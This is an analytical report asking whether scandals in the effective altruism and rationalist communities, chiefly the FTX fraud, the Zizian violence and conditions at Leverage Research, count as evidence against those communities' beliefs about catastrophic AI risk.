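# Community scandals as evidence about the reliability of AI risk beliefs

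## The communities, the risk beliefs and the argument from scandal

Effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community are overlapping movements, based mainly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members did much to turn worry about catastrophic AI into an organised field of research and policy. People in and around both movements have also caused several scandals. One of EA's largest donors committed fraud. Small groups on the edge of the rationalist scene psychologically harmed their members, and journalists link one of those groups to six violent deaths. Women have alleged sexual misconduct. Some critics think these episodes are also evidence about the AI warnings themselves. The argument from scandal is the inference from misconduct in a community to the unreliability of its beliefs.

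In this report, "AI risk beliefs" are the beliefs that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction, and that this is likely or near enough to need action now. Many people accept that a catastrophe is possible but doubt that it is close.

### How the movements came to worry about AI

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. At first they mostly gave money to malaria bednets and deworming programmes, and some donated a kidney, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recounts. They choose causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how much money already goes to it, and how much good extra money would do. This method led them to AI. If AI could kill everyone, the number affected is as large as it can be, and for years hardly anybody funded work on the problem. By late 2022 the movement's career advice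 service, 80,000 Hours, listed technical AI safety research and AI governance as its top two recommended careers. Other effective altruists took up "earning to give", which means getting rich in order to donate. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published weeks before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, gave FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as an example. By his own account, he had set up the company so that he could give away 99% of the proceeds.

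The worry about AI predates the rationalist community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded an institute on the subject about 25 years ago. He later wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on how to think more rationally, and the community formed around those posts and LessWrong, the forum he started. Readers who came for the advice on reasoning also found the argument about AI there. Many of today's prominent safety researchers say his essays or his Harry Potter fan fiction led them to join the field.

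AI safety is harder to define as a field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining it as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems fits badly with how AI safety researchers and organisations describe their work. Some of its founding figures were academics. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley. Most of their colleagues long regarded the subject as "very fringe", according to the AI professor David Krueger, so the field grew largely outside universities, with money from donors.

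A few organisations recur throughout the story:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is Yudkowsky's institute, a nonprofit that works on making smarter-than-human AI safe.
- The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which several prominent LessWrong posters founded, runs workshops on forming accurate beliefs and getting things done. It mostly avoids talk of AI.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism is the movement's main coordinating organisation.
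- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the best-known funder of AI safety. It began, as GiveWell (2017) explains, as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.
- The FTX Future Fund paid for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It lasted from February to November 2022 and gave out about $100 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry.

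Coefficient Giving (2025) says it "jumpstarted" AI safety from 2015 onwards. It has an interest in saying so, but outsiders who dislike the result describe the funding in much the same way. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, counts more than $205 million in Coefficient Giving funding since January 2024 for groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. EA donors dominate AI safety funding but provide only a small part of global health funding.

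Money is only one of the ties. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years, as the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of both, points out in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Transformer's reporter thought it hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at one of the big AI companies. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who set out to report on the community's worst groups, interviewed exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. People in this network share employers, funders, housing and friends, and so learn much of what they believe from one another. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that the communities have merged into one "epistemic community"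 with common values and ways of producing knowledge, which its members sustain through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

Interests vary within these communities. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animal welfare and seldom think about AI, and plenty of rationalists take part for the essays and social events.

### The episodes

- **November 2019.** Members of a breakaway group, later nicknamed the Zizians, blockade a CFAR reunion in California, and police arrest them.
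- **2021.** Zoe Curzi publishes an account of her time at Leverage Research, a nonprofit close to the rationalists. Jessica Taylor follows with one about MIRI and CFAR; the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander disputes where she lays the blame, and she disputes his version in turn.
- **November 2022.** FTX collapses. In the same month a quarrel between the Zizians and their landlord ends in a stabbing and a fatal shooting.
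- **November 2023.** A jury finds Bankman-Fried guilty of fraud and money laundering.
- **January 2025.** The landlord dies in a second stabbing, allegedly by a follower of the group. Three days later a shootout in Vermont kills a Border Patrol agent and one of the group's associates.

The allegations of sexual assault and misconduct around MIRI, CFAR and the wider rationalist scene were made at different times. The journalist Max Read reviewed them in his newsletter Read Max (2025) and found "a lot of credible reporting", but declined to endorse the accusations on one anonymous website.

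### The argument, step by step

Critics rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The episodes happened.
2. They are signs of a network whose members trust insiders and discount warnings and dissent.
3. The same network produced AI risk beliefs and spread them.
4. So AI risk beliefs deserve less confidence.

Each step of the argument can fail separately. The episodes are not equally well established. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried, whereas much of what people know about Leverage rests on former members' testimony. The claim about the network needs more than a list of bad events, because every large community has some, and a few small groups may not be typical of the movements around them. The claim about where the beliefs came from is partly true at best. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, decades before LessWrong existed, that ever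 more capable machines might come to dominate people (Tech Policy Press, *Contesting AI Safety*). The network also no longer pays for everything. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post that relies on its author's own data, government money overtook philanthropy in the field around 2023.

Even if every premise holds, one could draw either a weak conclusion, that the network's endorsement of AI risk beliefs should count for less, or a strong one, that the beliefs are probably false.

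Suppose a reader studies the question alone and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She then learns that hundreds of clever people who have spent years on the subject are much more worried, and she raises her estimate to 10%. If the scandals convince her that those people mostly repeat one another, she should move back towards 3%. This is the weak conclusion, which only reverses the increase she made because she trusted their judgment. To go below 3%, she would need new evidence about AI or some reason to think that the network's belief in a claim is evidence against it.

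The weak conclusion therefore matters most to people who hold their view by deferring to people they trust, without checking the reasons themselves. It also has some force against those who did check, because the essays our reader studied "alone" quite possibly came from the same forums, whose members decided which arguments to write up and which objections to answer.

### Who draws which conclusion

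The economist Tyler Cowen came closest to making the full argument, a few days after FTX collapsed. In *A simple point about existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2022), he observed that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the threat to the fund itself, though they were as close to it as anyone could be. "I am thus skeptical about their ability to predict existential risk more generally," he wrote. ("Existential risk" normally means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) He reasons that people who missed a danger so close to them are unlikely to do better with systems that are more complex and more distant.

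The argument from scandal only works if both cases call for the same skill. Spotting the threat to the fund meant questioning one man's honesty and his accounts, whereas judging the danger from AI means predicting what future machines will do and whether anyone can control them. Cowen has used "existential risk" for both a bankruptcy and the end of humanity within two sentences. Still, he doubts the forecasters and would rather fund talent and good institutions than more precise predictions, but he does not claim that AI is safe.

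Most journalists who wrote about FTX were interested in effective altruism as a moral outlook, and whether it excuses or encourages bad behaviour, rather than in beliefs about AI risk. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (McBain, 2023) ran in the New Statesman under the question "Will the idealist philosophy survive the conviction of its crypto king?" A writer in The New Republic had already suggested that a rethinking of effective altruism might be the one good thing to come of the collapse. One can reject effective altruism's moral outlook entirely and still think that AI is dangerous.

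The writers on the Zizians come closer to addressing the beliefs themselves. Max Read thinks that "the whole Rationalist program effectively generates potential cult subjects". In his account, Rationalists prize following an argument to a strange conclusion, and they lose the useful ability to answer "that sounds nuts" and walk away. He treats the belief in a coming superintelligence as the most famous product of this habit. This casts suspicion on the belief because of how people arrive at it, and it is probably the best version of the argument from scandal that any of the journalists offers. But Read never examines the case for AI risk, so he gives no reason to think this particular conclusion is wrong.

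Byron (2025), in *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us*, quotes the podcaster Brace Belden on the Zizians: "This seems to be a religion for the tech era." She also reports that many groups in Silicon Valley share the Zizians' fear of AI, but only the Zizians have allegedly killed anyone, which makes it harder to blame that fear for the violence.

AI ethics researchers, who focus on the harm that existing systems do, were at odds with AI safety before FTX collapsed. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until a dispute in 2020 over a paper on large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Her Wired article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) mentions the "crypto scandal" near the start, then turns to funding. "Research priorities follow the funding," she writes. Her examples include the $704 million that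 the AI company Anthropic had raised the year before, most of it, she says, from EA billionaires, and a major machine learning conference's safety workshop, which offered $100,000 in prizes and advertised the Future Fund as its sponsor.

Gebru calls the AI apocalypse "hypothetical" and says that the privileged few imagined it. But she does not infer this from Bankman-Fried's fraud, and her complaint would stand if he had been honest. Her paper with Torres, which her institute, DAIR, presents on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the ambition to build human-level AI to a family of ideologies that they argue have roots in eugenics. This is a debunking argument based on the origins of the ideas, and it does not rely on scandal. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the TESCREAL label explains anything.

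Three comments under a copy of Gebru's essay on the EA Forum show different reactions to criticism, though they are very weak evidence about the network as a whole. The person who posted the essay proposed a database of "misinformation" about EA in the press. Another commenter dismissed such articles as bad-faith hit pieces but opposed the database, partly because it would remind people of Scientology. A third thought Gebru was wrong about the funders' influence and suggested that the best answer was to work on the harms she listed.

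Some critics attack the network's habits of thought without relying on a scandal. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics, Part 1*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that many of EA's central texts come from young authors without advanced degrees or much of a publication record, and that on the movement's open forum "not everyone's voice is treated equally". Transformer's reporter describes a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". Both arguments support the weak conclusion, arguably better than any crime could, because they concern how people in the network form their beliefs.

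The most detailed accounts come from people with inside experience and are mostly about conduct. Curzi reported that colleagues at Leverage "genuinely thought we were going to take over the US government". Taylor, an AI researcher herself, told Brennan how rationalists who distrust ordinary experts can end up following a guru: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." Her remark criticizes how some rationalists form beliefs but doesn't address whether AI is dangerous.

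Brennan's article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in August 2025, draws on interviews with ten people who had been in or near such groups. Several of them thought the fear of AI had done damage. If the world may end soon, every household quarrel can seem to matter enormously, and people who lack the skills for safety research may attach themselves to anyone who offers them a role in preventing disaster. Here the beliefs help to explain the scandals, but this does not mean that the scandals count against the beliefs, because a true warning can also unhinge people. Brennan lists the early warnings about AI among the things rationalists are good for.

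## FTX: warnings about a trusted donor and what became of them

Several leaders of effective altruism had heard serious complaints about FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, more than four years before the company collapsed. Some of them went on to praise him in public and help him give his money away. Tyler Cowen criticized the people closest to FTX for failing to see the threat to it, but critics also see the leaders' response to the earlier complaints as a sign of how the movement treats bad news about its own members.

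FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade digital coins, went bankrupt after billions of dollars of those deposits had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried had started. The first complaints were about Alameda and came before FTX existed.

### Alameda and the walkout of April 2018

Much of what the public knows about the warnings comes from TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. The magazine interviewed seven people and read documents from the time. Several sources spoke anonymously, and the leaders they criticised declined to answer or did not respond.

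Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when he met William MacAskill in 2013. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and became the movement's best-known advocate, persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and donate the money. In autumn 2017, after a few years at the trading firm Jane Street, Bankman-Fried launched Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre. They planned to give half the profits to EA causes.

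The movement also supplied money and staff. Luke Ding, a former currency trader and EA donor, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. TIME's sources thought other lenders would have taken months to provide a similar amount and would have offered worse terms. "Almost everyone who came on in those early days was an EA," said Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer at Alameda.

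Within months the managers were alarmed. According to Bouscal, they had no clear record of their trades and did not know how much money they had, while Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more trades and transfers. Two people told TIME that he had registered himself as the firm's sole owner, although an earlier agreement would have left him with 40%. Three former employees said he had inappropriate romantic relationships with people who worked for him.

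In early April 2018 four executives confronted Bankman-Fried in a conference room in Berkeley. In a document they wrote to prepare for the meeting, they accused him of "gross negligence", of "misreporting numbers" and of "failing to update investors on poor performance". They also wrote: "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." They offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he refused. He sat in silence, left, and refused the next day. All four resigned, and so did roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

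### What the leaders heard

Around the time of the confrontation and in the following months, Mac Aulay and others warned three of the most influential people in the movement about Bankman-Fried, according to four people who knew of the conversations. They spoke to MacAskill; Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the FTX Future Fund; and Holden Karnofsky, a leader of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). TIME's sources say that Mac Aulay questioned Bankman-Fried's honesty and described how he had taken control of the whole company.

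MacAskill (2024) remembers milder complaints. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, he writes that the unhappy managers described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and unwilling to settle for a lower return. He had no view on who was right. He relied most on an investor close to the dispute, who kept money in Alameda afterwards but put in less, and he concluded that the disagreement was about whether the firm was well run and would make a profit.

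MacAskill's list does not include lying. A reader on the EA Forum asked him to explain why his account differed from TIME's, and a week later another reader was still asking whether he planned to answer questions. But several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment read his account before he published it and told him it was accurate. Ben West, who also quit in 2018, remembers Bankman-Fried mainly as a bad manager. Some readers of Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite* believe the managers left because Bankman-Fried would not tell investors about $4 million that had gone missing. West checked the agenda for the meeting and did not find this issue on it.

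The managers may have quit for different reasons, so both accounts may be partly true. TIME does not report that any of the three leaders saw the managers' document, which contains the plainest accusations of dishonesty. But even by MacAskill's account, he knew that Bankman-Fried took reckless risks and that most of the firm's managers would no longer work for him.

By most accounts the leaders did little. Sources told TIME that the leaders treated the complaints as ordinary start-up squabbles or as one person's word against another's. In an email that the magazine read, one senior figure wrote that MacAskill had dismissed worries about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) cites one person with knowledge of the discussions, who said that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism considered the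 allegations that year and took no action. (Bankman-Fried was an investor in Semafor, as its reporters disclosed.)

Bouscal also claimed that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. MacAskill says he does not remember any threat. He told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg that he had asked the other person on the call, who agreed that the conversation was heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate anyone. MacAskill recalls that they were arguing about something else.

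The leaders also considered who was complaining. A senior member of the community told TIME that some of them distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at the Centre. Another former employee kept quiet because Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and his friendship with MacAskill made it risky for anyone who wanted a job in an EA organisation to criticise him. In this close network, the people who could judge a complaint knew both sides personally, and some of the witnesses depended on them for their next job.

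Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the Centre's American branch. TIME reports that leaders were debating his place on the board by the end of 2018. MacAskill says he asked the investor he trusted whether the board should remove Bankman-Fried, and the investor saw no need. An employee later suggested that Bankman-Fried leave, partly because the Centre now employed people who had quit Alameda and were unhappy with him. He agreed to step down in mid-2019, when the board began to reform itself. He left quietly, and outsiders could not have told from his departure that anything was wrong.

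### Success as a character reference

Bankman-Fried rebuilt Alameda in Hong Kong with a few allies and started FTX in the spring of 2019. FTX grew enormously, and by late 2021 he was one of the richest people in the industry. He was preparing to give away a great deal of money, with Beckstead in charge of his foundation. MacAskill agreed to advise the Future Fund without pay.

MacAskill says the success of Alameda and FTX changed his view of the earlier dispute. The people who left had expected Alameda to fail. When both companies prospered and well-known investors bought in, he took this to mean that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Some of the critics thought so too. One former employee wrote in March 2023 that he or she had "conceded epistemic defeat" by the time the companies were prospering, and compared Bankman-Fried to other successful bosses who are miserable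 to work for.

This reasoning is incomplete because the managers had made two claims. They predicted that the firm would go bust, and they accused its owner of lying to investors and neglecting the accounts. The firm's rapid growth was evidence against the prediction, but it didn't show whether he had stopped lying.

MacAskill also points out that during 2022 some of the old critics advised the Future Fund, took grants from it or traded on FTX, and some kept a large part of their savings there. A commenter on his post called this evidence "completely meaningless", since people stood to gain financially from staying close to FTX. The objection is strong for the grants and advisory roles, which gave people a reason to overlook their doubts. It is weaker for the savings, because someone who leaves much of their own money on an exchange presumably does not suspect the owner of stealing it.

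Other people were still uneasy. Jonas V, a commenter on the same post, says that in November 2021 he put the risk of FTX customers losing their funds at 10% a year, and lowered this to 5% in March 2022. He had heard that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly, partly to prop up the price of its own token. He was worried about hacks and bad investments, not fraud. He lost some of his savings in the bankruptcy. He told one person about all his concerns, but when he checked later, that person had forgotten most of them. He recalls that many people were too busy to talk or afraid to share sensitive information. He suspects that little of this information reached MacAskill, partly because he and others saw MacAskill as a supporter of Bankman-Fried.

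In March 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 1.3% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds within the year. Jonas V's estimate that month was nearly four times higher. At least one person inside the network was therefore more worried than the public forecasters, but that worry did not reach anyone who could have acted on it.

The same year, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. "You vouch for him?" Musk texted. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, adding that Bankman-Fried was dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. Musk had asked about Bankman-Fried's character, and MacAskill answered by describing his goals. MacAskill has since said that Bankman-Fried thought Twitter would be a profitable investment, and that he himself wanted to stay in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half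 his fortune. He now says he was too quick to assume that people who seemed to be "part of the EA team" were trustworthy and honest.

### The money

TIME counted more than $160 million in grants from the Future Fund to EA causes in under nine months. This is well above the figure of about $100 million in the EA Forum's entry on the fund, perhaps because some grants never reached the people who had been promised them. About $33 million went to organisations connected to MacAskill:

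- $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, where he sat on the advisory board.
- $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute, whose advisory board he chaired.

AI was one of the fund's priorities, and it even offered prizes for arguments that would change its forecasts about AI.

The largest sum went to Anthropic, a company whose founders had left OpenAI and wanted to put more emphasis on safety. In April 2022 it announced a $580 million funding round led by Bankman-Fried, with about $500 million coming from him and his companies. Because this was an investment rather than a gift, the shares passed to the FTX bankruptcy estate, which collects FTX's remaining assets to repay its creditors. The estate sold the shares in two batches in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

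FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, with more than $8 billion of customer money missing. John Ray, who took over the company, told Congress that he had never seen "such an utter failure of corporate controls". MacAskill wrote on Twitter that if Bankman-Fried had lied and misused customers' funds, "he betrayed me". A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

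### What critics infer

Critics conclude that the network's leaders trusted an insider over the people who warned them about him, and that his money discouraged them from doubting him. "If [Bankman-Fried] wasn't super wealthy, nobody would have given him another chance," a person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME.

In 2018 Bankman-Fried was not yet very rich, and MacAskill thought Alameda was a foolish venture that would fail, so greed does little to explain why he discounted the complaints. Friendship, distrust of Mac Aulay and uncertainty explain it better. By late 2021 Beckstead and MacAskill had a much stronger financial incentive not to reopen the old quarrel, because doing so would have put at risk the movement's second large source of money, including grants to organisations that MacAskill helped to run.

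Semafor's reporters more gently saw this as an ordinary human failing: "People want to see the best in those they rely on." They may well be right, but that is little comfort to a movement whose members hope to reason better than other people do.

### How well the defence holds up

Defenders reply that the warnings were not about fraud, and TIME's reporting supports them. None of the people who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 said they had warned about a specific crime, and none foresaw the scale of what happened. Prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, so the managers who left in April 2018 could not have witnessed it. Some of their complaints look alarming only in hindsight.

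MacAskill and Beckstead could have been more careful without predicting a fraud. Doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty and bookkeeping bore directly on whether they should run or advise a foundation associated with him and whether they should recommend him to others. They could have taken the money without vouching for him, or asked who sat on FTX's board. MacAskill now notes that FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer, and he thinks knowing this would have helped far more than better gossip about Bankman-Fried's character.

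The defenders add that FTX deceived professional investors too. It raised about $2 billion from outside investors, including Sequoia Capital and SoftBank, who had far more experience judging companies than a few philosophers did. This is a good reply to the claim that the fraud was obvious from public information.

It is a weaker reply to the charge that the leaders ignored what they had been told. Nothing in TIME's or MacAskill's account suggests that the people who left Alameda took their complaints to Sequoia or SoftBank. Alameda's early backers were much closer to the dispute, and the one MacAskill relied on later reduced their investment. A commenter under MacAskill's first statement after the collapse, *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), similarly argued that investors knew more about finance, but MacAskill and the people at the Future Fund knew more about Bankman-Fried.

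Investors also had less reason than the movement to worry about fraud. MacAskill now warns against relying on venture capitalists to catch it, because looking for it is often not in their interest. Venture funds make many risky bets and expect some to fail. The movement had lent Bankman-Fried its reputation and could not spread that risk across a portfolio.

Perhaps nobody in the movement could have known that customers' money was missing, so the defence succeeds on the fraud itself. But it does not justify the leaders' endorsement of Bankman-Fried, because they had reasons to keep some distance from him and moved closer instead.

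### Inquiries, and what stayed private

When TIME asked MacAskill and Beckstead about the warnings, both pointed to an independent investigation by the law firm Mintz. It was commissioned by Effective Ventures, two charities, one British and one American, that serve as the umbrella body for the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. Mintz finished in September 2023, after conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing tens of thousands of messages and documents.

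That December, Zach Robinson, chief executive of the American charity, announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (Robinson, 2023) that the investigation had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. A day later Halperin (2023), a lawyer at Mintz, confirmed this and added that witnesses at the trial had named only four people who knew, all FTX insiders.

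Effective Ventures published no further details. According to Robinson, publishing them might have exposed people who spoke in confidence and given up legal protections. TIME had reported that nobody accused the movement's leaders of a crime, so the published finding cleared them of something the magazine's sources had not alleged. It left open what they did with the warnings of 2018.

One critic, Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the board of Effective Ventures, called the investigation narrow in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024) and said it mainly concerned the organisation's legal exposure. Robinson (2024) writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that the leadership also wanted to learn whether anyone had done something that should affect whether they held influential positions. The public has not seen any conclusion the lawyers may have reached on that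 question.

Robinson opposes a second, public investigation. The first one and related legal work cost more than $750,000, and he doubts that people with sensitive information would cooperate unless an investigator left their names and the details out of the report. He thinks sceptics would not trust an investigator from inside the movement, and that an outsider might not satisfy the community, whose "standards for evidence and reasoning are unusually high". His point about confidentiality is fair, but his last reason would worry anyone who already suspects the network of being closed, because it judges an outside verdict by whether members approve of it. A commenter under Kagan's post gave a simpler reason to expect little from another inquiry, writing that "rumor mills are not very effective fraud detection mechanisms".

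The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened its inquiry into the British charity in December 2022 and used its power to demand documents several times. According to its *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the trustees acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse to protect the charity's money.

The Commission was more critical of how the charity was run in earlier years. Two trustees had ties to FTX, one as chief executive of its foundation and the other as an adviser to the Future Fund, which made it unclear whom they were acting for at any given time. Before October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest, and the charity gave them no formal training on handling conflicts. Staff did not follow the charity's financial rules consistently or review them regularly as its income grew. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee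 had acted against the charity's interests or failed to manage a conflict over FTX money. Both trustees resigned during the inquiry.

Effective Ventures (2024) announced, in its own words rather than the Commission's, that the Commission had "found no wrongdoing". It also quoted the Commission's remark that the trustees "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity", referring to weaknesses in the charity and its governance. The Commission's report is good evidence that the trustees behaved well after FTX failed, but the Commission did not examine how the movement's leaders had handled the complaints about Alameda.

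The two charities also settled with the bankruptcy estate. Together they paid $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid about $4.2 million and the American one about $22.5 million.

### Lessons and new rules

MacAskill said little in public for well over a year. He had a blog post ready in March 2023, but the Mintz lawyers feared it would influence other witnesses, and he recalls that they came close to threatening to resign. On its own lawyers' advice, Effective Ventures required staff and board members to get approval for any public comment on FTX in the first months. Legal caution is normal after a bankruptcy, but it meant that the movement's members argued about the affair without hearing much from the people who knew most about it.

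When MacAskill did speak, in April 2024, he argued against what he called "EA exceptionalism". Without evidence to the contrary, he wrote, people should assume that effective altruists are about as likely to commit crimes as others of their background. He described a "crazy halo effect" around Bankman-Fried and recalled a successful crypto investor with no ties to EA who had told him, "He is a god." He now puts more weight on how a company is governed than on whether good people run it, and says he has this in mind when he thinks about AI companies. According to a listener's notes, *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (AnonymousTurtle, 2024), he said that FTX had not made him reconsider EA's principles.

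In a comment on MacAskill's post, Ryan Carey argued that EA had contributed to the fraud through its people, its investors, the good publicity it gave Bankman-Fried and a version of its own ideas. Another commenter wanted the movement to present itself only as a victim, because any admission of fault would help the public confuse the movement with the fraud. MacAskill had drawn a lesson about obeying rules, but Jonas V thought most effective altruists already behaved well enough and lacked the courage to confront a colleague who did not.

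Effective Ventures changed a good deal:

- Both charities hired chief executives, and every board member from before the collapse has left. When they choose new ones, they put more weight on operational experience and integrity, and less on philosophy and familiarity with EA.
- Staff check the background of anyone who gives or seems likely to give more than $50,000, and they keep a list of people whose money they will not accept.
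- Trustees and chief executives have to report conflicts of interest, and whistleblowers have better protection.
- The boards decided to close the umbrella and turn its projects into independent organisations, so that one project's mistake would no longer endanger the rest.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's donor checks predate the Future Fund. The Centre promised to vet its donors after American prosecutors charged another crypto donor, Ben Delo, in a case about money-laundering controls. According to Semafor, it hired an outside firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. Robinson does not know how much effort went into those earlier checks. He doubts that even the present ones would have uncovered the fraud at FTX, because the screening tool relies mostly on misconduct that the authorities have already found. He thinks expert financial audits might have uncovered it.

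Robinson writes that Effective Ventures is also now more likely to consider judgements of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. Under that approach, the 2018 complaints from Alameda ought to count. Whether they would in practice depends on who hears them and how much money is at stake, and the approach has not yet been publicly tested with a major donor.

### A judgement about a person

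MacAskill and the others had to decide whether to believe Mac Aulay or Bankman-Fried, and later whether success had changed him. Their evidence was private, often second-hand, and came from people with their own grudges and friendships. By contrast, the arguments about AI are public, experiments bear on some of them, and critics who have never met an effective altruist can check them for mistakes. The episode counts mainly against taking these leaders' word for things, because they vouched for Bankman-Fried and were wrong.

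## Isolation and secrecy at Leverage Research, MIRI and CFAR

The managers who left Alameda could complain to people outside the firm, but members of a small group can lose that option. If a member's colleagues are also her housemates, friends and therapists, and she isn't allowed to discuss her work with anyone else, she will seldom meet a person who doubts what the group believes. Former members have described similar conditions at Leverage Research, a nonprofit that studied psychology. Jessica Taylor says much the same happened around MIRI and CFAR, though her former colleagues dispute a good deal of her account.

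### Life at Leverage Research

Leverage grew out of EA and rationalist meetups in the Boston area. Geoff Anders and a few others founded it in 2011, and they lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and later in Oakland. They hoped to make people more capable by figuring out how the mind works.

Leverage's researchers first developed Connection Theory, which they thought could explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. Brennan describes two techniques that went with it. In "charting", a researcher drew a diagram of how one person's mental processes connected. In "belief reporting", people firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Some people acted on these reports. For example, someone who reported not loving a partner might end the relationship, even if the report only reflected a passing irritation.

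The researchers soon noticed that Connection Theory left much unexplained, and some turned to bodywork and New Age practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other signals that people don't consciously notice. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, many decided that the occult was a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious. Eventually, colleagues had to work around one another's beliefs about demons and magic even to decide whose turn it was to get the groceries, and rival factions fought each other with rituals. Anders closed the original organisation in 2019.

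Most of the arrangements that isolated people had an innocent reason. Shared housing, for example, saved money. Leverage also provided meals and transport, handled its researchers' mail, and looked after people left in crisis by a psychological session. Many researchers therefore got their work, therapy, friends, lovers and housing through the organisation, and some felt helpless when they left.

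Zoe Curzi's 2021 account shows how much power this gave the trainers. In a passage quoted in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she writes that trainers often did "deep psychological work" with people they also lived with, relied on for friendship or made funding decisions about. Trainees who rejected a trainer's theory of their minds risked their income and friendships. Curzi says it took her years after leaving to trust her own judgment again.

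Leverage's research groups also kept their work secret from one another. Some had ordinary projects, such as launching the cryptocurrency Reserve, and stayed fairly normal. They might have objected to what was happening elsewhere if they had known about it. The most troubled groups knew just as little about the others and began to suspect sabotage. Leverage disliked firing people and moved them between groups instead, so it kept both people its methods were harming and people who were harming others.

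### Leverage and its critics

Outsiders in the rationalist and EA communities published criticism of the evidence for Leverage's Connection Theory in 2012 and 2014, and in 2018 another critic asked why the organisation had produced so little for its time and money. Leverage took the Connection Theory paper off its website, and in 2016 its head of operations asked the Internet Archive to exclude the site so that readers would look at the newer material.

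Leverage's communications officer later gave a frank explanation of the silence. Staff preferred doing more research to writing up what they had done. As their private vocabulary grew, their work became harder to explain, and outsiders had more questions and doubts. Staff felt attacked, and some perhaps withdrew from neighbouring communities. Brennan reports that people from Leverage had to justify their employer at parties and so went to fewer of them. Public criticism therefore did little to correct the group and may have isolated it further.

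Curzi wrote that Anders had everyone who left sign an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of Leverage. In 2021 a board member of Paradigm, Leverage's sister organisation, replied that the document was never legally binding, that just over half of the departing staff had signed it, and that anyone should feel free to criticise Anders. After Curzi's account appeared, some effective altruists decided to send her $15,000 and set aside another $85,000 for people who wrote similar accounts, because they thought former members were afraid to speak. This funding is evidence against critics' description of the whole network as closed, although it came two years after the original Leverage had shut down.

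Other former members described better experiences. One wrote anonymously on LessWrong in October 2021 that they had refused several experiments without trouble, moved out of the shared house early on, and talked freely about work with a counsellor and partners outside Leverage. For this person, the worst part of the job was the hostility of effective altruists and rationalists, including hate mail. A second former employee agreed. But the first also knew of at least two colleagues who had seriously bad experiences. The same person complained that rationalists tended to dismiss former members' positive accounts as brainwashing.

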